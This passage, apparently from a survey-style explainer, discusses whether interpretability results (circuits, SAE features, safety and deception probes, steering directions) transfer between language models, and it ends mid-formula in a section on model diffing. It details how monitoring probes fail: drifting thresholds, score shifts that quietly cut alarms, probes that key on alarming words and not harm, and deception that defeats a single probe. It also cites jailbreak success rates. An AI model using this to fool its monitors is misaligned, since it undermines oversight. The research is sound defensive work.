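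The two accounts agree on the sign, which every network Stander and colleagues trained computed with at least two neurons. They disagree on the rest, though both teams supported their accounts by intervening on the networks. Stander and colleagues concluded that it is very hard to be confident in an interpretation, even in such a simple setting. A researcher transferring a finding to another model may therefore carry over an algorithm that the source model never used. A good fit in the new model would not necessarily expose the mistake, since the wrong account also fitted the old one.

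Clock arithmetic has led to a similar dispute. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small Transformers to add on a clock with 59 hours. Networks with ordinary attention used the algorithm described above, which they call the Clock. Networks whose attention they fixed at a constant value seemed to use another, the Pizza. Both place the numbers on a circle. The Clock adds the two angles, which requires multiplication. The Pizza takes the point halfway between the two numbers and works out which slice of the circle it falls in, which requires only absolute values. The scores differ by one factor:

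Clock: cos(w·(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w·(a − b)/2)| · cos(w·(a + b − c))

On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, 6 + 7 and 10 + 3 both come to 1. The Clock gives the right answer the same score in both cases. The Pizza's extra factor is 0.97 for 6 and 7, which are neighbours, and 0.26 for 10 and 3, which are almost opposite. The factor is zero for 1 and 7, which are exactly opposite, because the point halfway between them is the centre of the circle, which lies in no slice.

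Zhong and colleagues had good evidence that the constant-attention network used a different algorithm from the ordinary network. When they isolated one circle at a time in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its outputs and the Clock formula about 75%. With one circle isolated, its accuracy also dropped to zero for some differences between *a* and *b*, while the ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. The full network compensated by combining several circles, and accuracy rose from 32.8% with one circle to 91.4% with three. Small changes in training settings could switch a network from one algorithm to the other, and some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza. If this account is right, a modest change in architecture can replace the algorithm as well as the components.

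*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) later described the two at a higher level, where they are the same. The paper starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The paper argues that the networks do something similar but approximate. Each frequency narrows the answer to a small set of candidates, and only the right answer is in every set. In the table above, the three best candidates are 12, 1 and 2 for k = 1, and 8, 1 and 6 for k = 5, so only 1 is in both sets.

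McCracken and colleagues also prove that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the clock's size. They found this pattern in Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without attention. They compare the Clock and Pizza circuits to two programs that use the same search procedure but store their data differently, so their compiled code differs.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* goes further and argues that the Clock circuit, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not arise naturally in training. It studies all the neurons that share a frequency as one group. In Zhong and colleagues' own published Clock and Pizza networks, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance within such a group, and the inputs formed the same disc in both networks. In a network that received the two numbers side by side instead of added together,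 the inputs formed a torus (the surface of a ring) in four dimensions, so a change in architecture can still change the shape of the representation.

Both sides may be right about different things. The first-layer representations look alike, but the outputs that Zhong and colleagues measured depended much more on the difference between *a* and *b* in one network than in the other. In the description the networks share, numbers lie on circles at several frequencies, and all the frequencies support the same answer. That is enough for a researcher who wants to know what to look for in a new network. Predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong also requires knowing whether opposite numbers are a weak point, which the shared description leaves out.

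### From Transformers to Mambas

Real language models do many jobs at once, and nobody has a complete list of their possible circuits. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compares Pythia-160M, a Transformer, with Mamba-130M to test how much carries over between the two architectures. Instead of attention heads, Mamba has a running state that it updates with each new token and reads to predict the next one.

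They first compared features. They trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on each of Pythia's 12 layers and Mamba's 24, ran a million tokens through both models, and matched latents by firing, so that a Pythia latent's partner could come from any Mamba layer. To interpret the result, they repeated the comparison with changes that should matter less:

| What the Pythia latents were compared with | Average best correlation |
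|---|---|
| New SAEs on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| SAEs on a Pythia model retrained from a different seed | 0.725 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.681 |
| Random SAEs | below 0.2 |

Changing the architecture lowered the average match score by only 0.044 more than retraining alone did. For over 60% of Pythia's latents, the match in Mamba scored within 0.05 of the match in the retrained Pythia. Matching latents also tended to sit at similar relative depths. A latent in layer 5 of Pythia usually had its counterpart near layer 10 of Mamba, which has twice as many layers.

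This is much closer agreement than the median correlation of 0.45 that Ognev and colleagues found between models from different developers. Pythia and Mamba trained on the same text and split it into the same tokens, which probably helped. Wang and colleagues also searched all of Mamba's layers, which gave each Pythia latent nearly 590,000 possible partners. The best matches were mostly simple latents that fire on a single word, prefix or punctuation mark. More complex latents had lower correlations, even when they shared a theme, because they fired most strongly on different examples of it. For this reason, Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature that only one architecture had.

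They then looked for the induction circuit in Mamba with *path patching*, a technique for finding which parts of a network carry a piece of information:

1. Run the model on a text with the pattern A, B, …, A, and record how strongly it predicts B.
2. Run it on a text in which another token replaces B.
3. Return to the original text, but replace the activations along one path with those from the altered text, and recompute only what depends on that path.
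4. Measure how far the score for B falls. A large fall means the path carries information that the prediction needs.

The running state in layer 17 mattered most, layer 20 had a weaker effect, and most other layers had almost none. Information about A and B entered this layer 17 state one position after B, where a small component that blends neighbouring tokens had combined them. When A appeared again, the model used the state to retrieve B. Mamba therefore uses the same method as a Transformer, storing B together with the token before it and then looking B up.

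A list of attention heads would not have helped with Mamba, which has none. The algorithm did carry over, but the information enters Mamba's state one position after B, so a researcher who expected it at B would have looked too early. Wang and colleagues saw the same delay in an early look at another task and could not explain it. Their comparison of circuits is qualitative and covers one simple, well-understood task in a small model, so it gives little reason to expect that complicated circuits carry over as well.

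### Do circuits survive a change of scale?

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applied methods developed on small models to Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, to study how it picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. The methods identified a small set of attention heads and other components that wrote the answer, but did not yield a full account of the algorithm. The heads seemed partly to track an answer's place in the list, such as "the second item", but this explanation was incomplete once the researchers replaced the usual letters with random labels.

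Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits for several simple tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Abilities and the kinds of components that support them appeared after similar amounts of training text at each size. Individual heads sometimes lost their role during training and other heads took it over, but the algorithm stayed the same. These results give some support for reusing an algorithm, but a list of the components that implement it can go out of date even within a single model if its developer continues training it.

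More recent work questions how much we can learn about a task from a list of components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tests whether circuits are *consistent*, meaning that most of the same parts appear across individual examples of a task, and *specific*, meaning that they differ from the circuits for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks (the parts of each layer that contain its neurons) were consistent but not specific, because the same MLP blocks appeared in circuits for many tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific but not consistent.

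Comparisons of circuits between models need a control. Suppose 70% of the components in a small model's circuit for a task have counterparts in the larger model's circuit for the same task. If 65% also have counterparts in the larger model's circuit for an unrelated task, almost all of the overlap comes from general-purpose components.

### Whether "the same circuit" has a clear meaning

Asking whether two models share a circuit for a task assumes that each has a definite one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

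They searched for explanations in two ways. First, they looked for parts of the network that still computed XOR perfectly on their own, and found 85. They then looked for ways to read each part's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found 45,543 in all, or about 536 per part. Second, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps, including when they intervened on those steps. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

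The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone.

Differences and matches between two models' circuits can both mislead. If a researcher finds one circuit in each model and they differ, both models might still contain both circuits. If they match, she may have picked that circuit from many candidates because it matched. As with dictionaries, she needs a baseline from the source model alone, so she has to repeat the search on that model with different example texts and settings.

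One reply, which Méloux and colleagues discuss, is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. A circuit that predicts what the model will do and how it will respond to interventions is useful even if another circuit would do so equally well. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. This reply works for plans that only need predictions, but it helps less when a plan removes a circuit in order to remove a behaviour, because other circuits may also produce that behaviour.

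Another option is to raise the standard for a good explanation. In these experiments, preferring the smallest circuit did not single one out. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for everything the network does, including why the excluded parts don't matter, and checking it against several independent criteria.

Critics can also point out that the networks were tiny and that most were trained on only one task. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four. A language model has to fit a huge number of tasks into its weights, so it may have less room for redundant circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may differ but say someone would have to show it.

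The work on clock arithmetic suggests another reply, which is that many circuits may be versions of one underlying algorithm. This helps when the explanations differ only in where they place the algorithm, but not when they propose different algorithms, as some of those for XOR did. The two accounts of the reordering networks, one with matrices and one with cosets, may be a real example of explanations that propose different algorithms, since both came from careful study of the same setup.

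### Models that agree on inputs and differ on reasoning

Plans that transfer circuits sometimes rely on the broader observation that models trained differently come to represent things in similar ways. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, asked whether this similarity extends to reasoning. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to 16 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They compared the models using *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 that measures how similarly two models arrange the same inputs, ignoring rotation and overall scale.

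One study split each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. The study infers that findings about how models process input should carry over between architectures, but that findings about reasoning in late layers probably won't.

This would be an important limit if it held up, since safety plans tend to focus on what a model does between reading a request and acting on it. But Usama and Chang did not trace any circuits. They extrapolated their conclusion about circuits from similarity scores, which are also hard to interpret. Untrained models were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so a high score can come from the shared architecture. Another of their comparisons gives 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with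 0.274 for the layers after the split. The safest conclusion is that similar activations do not imply similar circuits.

Their other tests weakly support that reading. They trained a probe on one model to predict whether it would answer correctly, then applied it to other models, where it was right 66% of the time. That is only about three percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that carried this information changed 1.5% of answers on the five problems that all the core models had solved, and 5.5% on a larger set of 224. The models therefore seem to share a little information about correctness but barely use it.

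On most subjects, the models were more alike on problems that few of them solved (0.897 overall) than on those that most of them solved (0.830). On mathematics the order reversed, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed use similar ones, whereas the other subjects allow many. They admit that they came up with this explanation after seeing the result. If it is right, circuit findings should carry over best for tasks with few good solutions, though the small networks differed considerably in their details even on clock arithmetic.

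### Which plans need the components and which need a template

Some plans work only if the same components do the same thing in the new model. Examples are a monitor that reads particular attention heads, an edit that switches those heads off, and a circuit diagram that auditors reuse without checking. This assumption can be reasonable for a lightly fine-tuned copy of the source model, where the heads keep their positions, and anyone can test it by repeating the original interventions. It is not reasonable for a larger model or a new architecture. Even in the same model, further training can change which heads perform a function.

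Other plans need only a template, a description of the algorithm that tells researchers what to look for. In the induction study, for example, Wang and colleagues knew what the circuit had to do, found the parts of Mamba that did it, and noticed where Mamba differed from the Transformer version. This kind of plan requires weak universality for the task and a method that works on the new model. If no part of the new model fits the template, the researchers find out right away and can start over.

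Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms on one network and both fitted perfectly, so a match between a template and a new model is weak evidence that the model uses that circuit unless rival templates fit worse. A team searching a new model for a known circuit should therefore also search for a plausible alternative and for a circuit that could not do the task. If the search seems to find all three, it is too permissive. The team should also use the template to predict something not used in the search, such as which inputs will make the model fail, and test that prediction on the new model.

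A plan that reuses only the method depends least on recurrence across models. Path patching requires activations that researchers can replace and a behaviour they can measure, and it worked on Mamba, which has no attention heads. However, researchers must interpret what they find from scratch, which proved hard in Chinchilla.

As with features, failing to find a known circuit is weak evidence that a model lacks the corresponding capability. A model without a known planning circuit may still plan using another algorithm, just as a network can do modular addition without the Clock algorithm, so the team also has to test for planning directly.

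## Reusing a safety probe or a steering direction

Unlike a circuit finding, a safety probe or steering direction is a single vector, so only one property of the source model has to recur in the target model. That makes it the easiest result to transfer. It is also easy to transfer incorrectly, because probes and steering directions look alike but need different conversions.

### Converting a direction for another model

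A team that has a direction on the source model and wants to use it on the target can work in five steps:

1. Run both models on the same texts and record their activations, at one layer in each. The texts need no labels.
2. Fit two linear maps, one from the source's activations to the target's and one back.
3. Convert the direction with the right map.
4. Choose the probe's alarm threshold, or the steering strength, afresh on the target.
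5. Test the result on labelled examples from the target, against a direction computed on the target itself and against a random one.

Which map is right in step 3 depends on what the direction is for. Let x be the source's activation on some text and y the target's activation on the same text. The fitted maps are

y ≈ M·x + b

x ≈ N·y + c

N is not simply the inverse of M, which does not exist when the two models have different widths.

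Steering adds a direction d to x, which changes the matching y from M·x + b to M·(x + d) + b. The source-to-target map therefore turns the steering direction d into M·d, and the offset b cancels.

A probe computes a score w·x, the sum of the activation's numbers weighted by the numbers in w. On the target the team has only y, so it has to estimate x from y:

w·x ≈ w·(N·y + c) = (Nᵀw)·y + w·c

The probe to use on the target is Nᵀw, where Nᵀ is the transpose of the target-to-source map N (N with its rows and columns swapped). The constant w·c shifts every score by the same amount, so it affects the threshold but not the ranking of texts.

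The quarter-turn example from earlier shows the rule at work. The target's activations are the source's turned by 90 degrees anticlockwise, so y = (−x₂, x₁), and undoing the turn gives x = (y₂, −y₁). The source probe for Arabic script is w = (1, 0), which reads x₁. Since x₁ equals y₂, the target probe has to read y₂, so it must be (0, 1). The formula agrees:

N = [ 0  1 ; −1  0 ],  Nᵀ = [ 0  −1 ; 1  0 ],  Nᵀ·(1, 0) = (0, 1)

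The Arabic citation that gave (3, −2) in the source gives (2, 3) in the target. The converted probe gives 3, which is the correct amount of Arabic, while the unconverted probe gives 2, which is the amount of citation.

The steering rule also sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) here, because Nᵀ and M are the same table for a pure rotation or reflection. The two rules give different results when the map stretches the space. Suppose the target doubles the first number and keeps the second, so that y = (2x₁, x₂). The source direction (1, 1) then becomes (2, 1) under the steering rule and (½, 1) under the probe rule. Used as a probe, the source direction scores two texts with activations (3, −2) and (1, 1) as 1 and 2. In the target, their activations become (6, −2) and (2, 1). The probe rule's direction still scores them 1 and 2, but the steering rule's direction scores them 10 and 5, which reverses their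 order.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much this matters in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They fitted a map from each model to each of the others on 12,800 pieces of neutral text from Wikipedia. They then carried over directions for truthfulness, which separate true from false answers to a public set of questions, and for sentiment, which separate positive from negative Yelp reviews. The six ordered pairs of models and two concepts give twelve cases. The table shows the carried direction's performance as a share of the performance of the target model's own direction, where 1 means it did as well and 0 means chance for a probe and no effect for steering.

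| Use in the target | Cases | Carried by the probe rule | Carried by the steering rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing in Gemma | 4 | 0.86 to 0.91 | −0.10 to 0.17 |
| Probing in Llama or Qwen | 8 | 0.81 to 0.91 | 0.62 to 0.87 |
| Steering with a direction from Gemma | 4 | −0.13 to 0.07 | 0.62 to 0.81 |
| Steering with a direction from Llama or Qwen | 8 | 0.21 to 0.85 | 0.44 to 0.93 |

The wrong rule ruined every probe transferred into Gemma and every steering direction transferred out of it. Gemma's activations at the chosen layer have a norm of about 40,000, compared with about 10 in Llama and 40 in Qwen, and most of the difference between its class averages lies along directions that have little to do with the concept. Between Llama and Qwen, the wrong rule kept 62% to 86% of a probe's performance, so a team that used it there could easily conclude that the models share the concept only roughly.

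Sadeghi and Becker also tested maps limited to rotations and reflections, for which the two rules are the same. These maps transferred probes about as well as the probe rule in ten of the twelve cases, but did clearly worse in the two sentiment cases where the target model was Gemma.

### Why a good probe can be a poor steering direction

Even within one model, the direction that best detects a concept may not be the one that best changes behaviour. Suppose harmful and harmless texts differ on average by (1, 1), and texts within each class have a variance of 1 along the first axis and 9 along the second. The most obvious probe is the *mean difference*, (1, 1). It separates the class averages by 2, but the scores within each class have a variance of 10. A probe of (1, 1/9), which gives the noisy axis less weight, separates the averages by only 1.11, but with a variance of 1.11. If the scores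 follow bell curves, the mean difference has an AUROC (the chance that a harmful text outscores a harmless one) of 0.67, and the adjusted probe has 0.77. The mean difference is better for steering, because adding it moves the average harmless text to the average harmful one, while adding (1, 1/9) moves it only a ninth of the way along the second axis.

Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions between these two extremes. They scaled each direction so that it changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. For truthfulness, a direction close to the best probe steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, although part of that result depended on using different texts for probing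 and steering. A team that keeps only its probe's weights may lack the direction it needs for steering, so it helps to save the class averages too.

Probes and mean differences also lost different amounts when each was transferred between models by its own rule. Probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's AUROC above chance. Mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the target's own steering effect, a smaller share than the probe kept in 11 of the 12 cases.

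The gap between probes and steering is smaller than it looks. AUROC cannot rise above 1, so a probe near that ceiling can lose much of its separation between classes while its AUROC hardly changes. Sadeghi and Becker therefore converted the scores to the distance between the two classes in units of their spread. The transferred probes kept 65% to 79% of that distance and beat steering in nine of twelve cases. By the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had fixed before the experiment, nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive. The maps also explained only 0.13 to 0.47 of the variance on texts about truthfulness and sentiment, compared with 0.48 to 0.70 on neutral text, so some of the loss in steering probably comes from the maps.

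Comparing directions can miss a successful transfer. In the sentiment results, the mean differences carried from Llama and Qwen into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own, yet steered Gemma 0.72 and 0.70 times as strongly as its own did. A team that required the directions to match would have discarded both, which is a good reason for the test in step 5 to measure behaviour.

### Between two sizes of one family

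Reuse should be easier between models from the same family trained on the same data. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* transferred probes from Pythia-70m to Pythia-160m without retraining. Averaged over eight classification tasks, transferred probes that used the full activation were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model. Probes that used only a few SAE latents transferred worse on code and language tasks, but retraining them on the same latents recovered the lost accuracy.

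The same researchers then steered Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters to answer in another language. For each language, they took 100 pairs of sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament and subtracted the average activation on English tokens from the average on the other language's tokens. They tested the resulting direction on 163 prompts, none of which asked for that language. The table shows the share of responses in the target language for a selection of the 20 languages.

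| Language | 9B, own direction | 9B, carried from 2B | 2B, own direction | 2B, carried from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Spanish | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Swedish | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Greek | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Czech | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Hungarian | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| French | 0.09 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

Transfer varies widely by language, which the average obscures. The German direction transfers almost perfectly both ways. The Greek direction almost fails from the small model to the large one and keeps a little over half its effect the other way, although each model can be steered into Greek with its own direction. Languages that are common in the web text that the researchers used to fit the maps tended to transfer better. This may be because a map can be wrong about features that its texts rarely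 contain, as noted earlier, or because the two models represent rarer languages less alike. Refitting the maps with more Greek text would help to tell these explanations apart. The 9B model's own French direction barely worked, while the one transferred from the smaller model did work, so a direction computed on the target model is not always an upper limit on how well a transferred one can perform.

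Results were weaker when the researchers steered chat versions of the models to follow formatting instructions. No transferred direction worked better than the target model's own, and transfer from the small model to the large one was generally poor. The researchers suspect that the special tokens marking turns in a chat caused the problem. They had not trained their maps on these tokens, but had computed the steering directions at the end of prompts that contained them. Safety behaviour also occurs in chats, so a team should fit its maps on conversations in the target model's chat format and include examples of the behaviour it cares about.

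In an analysis of GPT-2, SAE latents that respond to sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while those that respond to meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. This suggests that directions for deception and harm, which concern meaning, could transfer badly even if directions transfer well on average.

In *Turning the Spell Around*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) computed a *safety direction* s, the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. They built it permanently into the model by adding α·s·mᵀ to each weight matrix W that writes into the residual stream, where m is the average row of W and α sets the strength. For an input z, the output then gains α·(m·z) along s. They computed s for the chat versions of Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B, both of width 5,120, and tried each model's direction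 on the other without a map.

On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, attacks succeeded against the original 14B model 81.2% of the time. Using the model's own direction reduced this to 43.9%, and using the 32B model's direction reduced it to 34.5%. For the 32B model, the rate fell from 83.3% to 72.6% with its own direction and to 76.9% with the 14B model's. No score on six general benchmarks fell by more than 2.1 points when the models used each other's directions.

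This result is surprising because separately trained networks have no obvious reason to use the same axes, and two unrelated directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.014 in magnitude. The two Qwen models may have more in common than most pairs do, or the edit may make models refuse more for reasons that depend only loosely on the direction. Testing a random direction would have helped distinguish these explanations, but the experiment compared only the original models, their own directions and the exchanged ones. It also did not show whether the exchanged directions made the models refuse more harmless requests. The result is worth following up, but it would be unwise to skip the map because of it.

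### Between a base model and its successors

Reusing a probe without a map between the two models makes more sense when the target model was derived from the source model. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. He then applied each probe unchanged to the developer's chat version of the same base model and to a *distilled* reasoning model, which DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the base on 800,000 samples curated with its stronger model R1.

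The training set was XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. Many of the safe prompts contain alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?", so a probe cannot succeed by spotting the word "kill". Tsatsos always tested on prompt types that were absent from the probe's training data. AUROCs ranged from 0.878 to 0.931 on the base models, and the change on the successors ranged from −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of prompts, from OR-Bench, the change ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

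Probes kept working even though the successors had changed considerably. In each model, Tsatsos measured the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one. Distillation rotated it by 30° to 35° and chat training by 17° to 34°. Directions for properties unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation was probably a general effect of the extra training.

The two-number example shows why a moderate turn does little damage. If the target had turned the direction (1, 0) by 30 degrees, to (0.87, 0.5), the old probe would still read 0.87 for every unit of the property and would rank texts in roughly the same order. After a 90-degree turn, the property would add nothing to the reading. If a turn of θ is the only cause of lost separation, the old probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the original separation. For a successor whose own probe has an AUROC of 0.93, a 30-degree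 turn would lower the old probe's AUROC only to about 0.90. The probes on the distilled models kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% implied by the angles. Some of the turn may have been into directions that the probe does not read.

The angle was a poor guide to whether a probe still worked, so Tsatsos recommends measuring transfer directly. Probes trained on the successor scored 0.006 to 0.033 higher than reused ones. The study used only 450 training prompts, two model families and one distillation recipe. Tsatsos excluded successors made by reinforcement learning alone because they had barely changed from their base models, which made them too easy a test.

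It is less clear that the probes detect harm. A simple classifier using only the prompt text reached an AUROC of 0.728 on XSTest, far below the probes. On OR-Bench it reached 0.640 and the probes 0.669 to 0.840, so the margin shrank to 0.03 for one family. A probe that responds to alarming language can transfer perfectly and still be poor at detecting harmful requests. Running a text-only baseline on the target is the easiest way to avoid mistaking a detector of alarming language for a detector of harm.

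### Why the threshold does not come with the direction

AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks texts, but a monitor also needs a threshold. A probe that keeps its AUROC on a new model can still flag more benign texts at the same threshold. In Tsatsos's results, the base models' probes flagged, at the default threshold, 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign. The same probes had nearly the same AUROCs on the distilled models but flagged 38% to 68% of those prompts.

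Even a small change in false alarms is expensive when the target behaviour is rare. Suppose a developer monitors one million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and the probe catches 90% of them:

| False-alarm rate | Harmful exchanges caught | False alarms | Alarms per real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 112 |
| 2% | 90 | 19,998 | 223 |

The reviewers do twice the work without finding anything more. Yet if the scores of harmless and harmful exchanges follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC is 0.995 in the first row and 0.991 in the second. A transfer study that reports AUROC to two decimal places would show 0.99 for both.

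A shift in the scores can do similar damage without changing AUROC. Leaving out the constant w·c in the probe rule causes such a shift, and further training can cause one too. In the first row's case, raising every score by 0.27 standard deviations increases false alarms to 2% and lets the probe catch 94% of harmful exchanges, so the reviewers notice that something has changed. Lowering every score by the same amount reduces false alarms to about 0.5%, but the probe then catches only 84%. Reviewers would see half as many alarms, which looks like an improvement.

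A team can easily reset the probe's false-alarm rate by scoring a large sample of the target's ordinary traffic and setting the threshold at the score that only 1% of exchanges exceed. This needs no labels, because harmful exchanges are too rare in the sample to matter. Measuring how many harmful exchanges the probe still catches requires many labelled harmful examples from the target. If the probe catches 90 out of 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%.

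The threshold also depends on the kind of text. Tsatsos set one that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench on the same models. If a threshold fails after a change of model, a team should check whether the traffic has also changed before blaming the model.

### Probes built for production

Developers have begun to build probes into the systems that guard their models against misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, explains that probes are attractive because they reuse activations the model has already computed, which takes much less compute than having another language model read the full text.

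Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a probe that reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, the model it protects. Researchers trained the probe on exchanges that a separate classifier, fine-tuned from the same model, had scored for harmful content. The probe's score determines which exchanges go on to a second classifier that needs more compute. To compare systems, the researchers set each one's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. In the million-exchange example, that would mean about 1,000 false alarms.

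This design makes it fairly easy to train a new probe for each new model. The labels depend only on the texts, so the same labelled exchanges can train the next probe once the new model has processed them. Training on more than about a quarter of the exchanges did not improve the probe. Carrying the old probe over would also require activations from the new model, plus the fitted maps. Anthropic's default probe reads every layer, so it would need a map for each one, and a way to pair up layers if the new model has more.

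A prompt that asks for a bomb recipe is harmful whichever model receives it, so prompts labelled for properties of the text can be used again to train a probe on a new model. Tsatsos counts collecting labelled prompts again as work that reusing a probe avoids, but for these properties that is mainly true for someone who has the old probe without its training data, such as an outside auditor. The old probe can also serve as a check, since a new probe that disagrees sharply with it deserves a closer look.

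### Deception probes

Deception is harder because it depends on what the model does, so the same text may need different labels for different models. The source model may lie on a question that the target answers honestly. Sadeghi and Becker had a milder form of this problem with a third concept, whether a model can answer a factual question correctly. They had to label the questions separately for each model, and the labels agreed only moderately between models (0.56 to 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Probes carried over from the source model still kept 89% to 96% of the target probe's above-chance AUROC, which is encouraging for other properties that depend on the model's behavior.

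Published scores for deception probes are often close to perfect. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of at least 0.998 at every model size tested, with the probe's main setting chosen separately for each dataset, layer and model. These scores show that a linear probe can separate the honest and deceptive examples in a dataset, but not that the same probe would work on another dataset or model.

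Changing the dataset alone can greatly reduce a probe's performance. On the base Llama 3.1 8B, Tsatsos measured an AUROC of 0.908 for the probe on XSTest and 0.669 on OR-Bench, a fall of 0.24. By comparison, the most that any probe lost by being reused on a successor model instead of retrained there was 0.033, about a seventh as much. These probes detect harmful requests, not deception, but the result suggests that a new kind of text can degrade a reused probe more than a closely related new model does.

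A deception probe could fail in the same way, because "deception" seems to cover several things that models represent differently. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the wording of the system prompt, the instructions given before a conversation, accounted for 70.6% of the variation in their performance. Choosing the best single probe for all kinds of deception improved AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline, compared with 0.108 for choosing the best probe for each kind. The second figure is an upper limit because those probes were chosen with hindsight, but on artificial data, probes aimed at a known type of deception also often beat the baseline. If this is right, a team would have to carry over a set of probes and test each one separately, since any of them could fail while the others still worked.

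*Rift* (2026) tries to transfer a deception probe between model families without fitting a map. It uses the same 48 neutral prompts as anchors for every model and describes each activation by its cosines with the anchors' activations. Rotating the whole activation space doesn't change these cosines. In the quarter-turn example, with source anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the activation (3, −2) has cosines of 0.83 and −0.55. In the target, the anchors are at (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the activation is (2, 3), and the cosines are the same. Because every activation is described by 48 cosines, a probe trained on them can run on any model that has processed the anchors, whatever its width.

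The strongest result in *Rift* is that a probe trained only on English lies detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUROC of 1.000, even when honest and deceptive texts had matching lengths. A perfect score in four new languages suggests that the lies were easy to tell from the truth. Transfer between model families was more fragile when text lengths were matched, so some of the apparent transfer may have come from differences in length. Within one family, transfer between different ways of eliciting lies averaged 0.873.

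Training a new deception probe on the target can take much more data than Anthropic's misuse probe did. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes on three large open models, Qwen3.5-397B, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-3 Ultra, with up to 152,980 examples from 28 families of scenarios, half honest and half deceptive. Increasing the training data from 39,000 examples to the full set raised the AUROC in all twelve comparisons, and the gain was statistically significant in nine. Reusing a probe from another model could save some of this work, but checking it still requires examples of deception from the target. A team that cannot find enough of them can train a copy of the target to deceive.

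## Auditing a new model by comparing it with models already studied

A probe can find only a property that someone has thought to look for. Comparing a new model with models that researchers already understand could also reveal flaws nobody expected. This method is called *model diffing*, and it resembles the way programmers review an update by reading the lines that changed. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to an OpenAI team in 2018 and explains that interest grew as more researchers came to expect universal features. If two models share most of their features, an auditor can concentrate on the few they don't share.

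### How a crosscoder shows a difference

A *crosscoder* is a dictionary trained on two or more models at once. For each text it computes one amount per latent from all the models' activations together, and it gives each model its own decoder. For models A and B, and leaving out the constant offsets:

A's activation ≈ f₁·a₁ + f₂·a₂ + …

B's activation ≈ f₁·b₁ + f₂·b₂ + …

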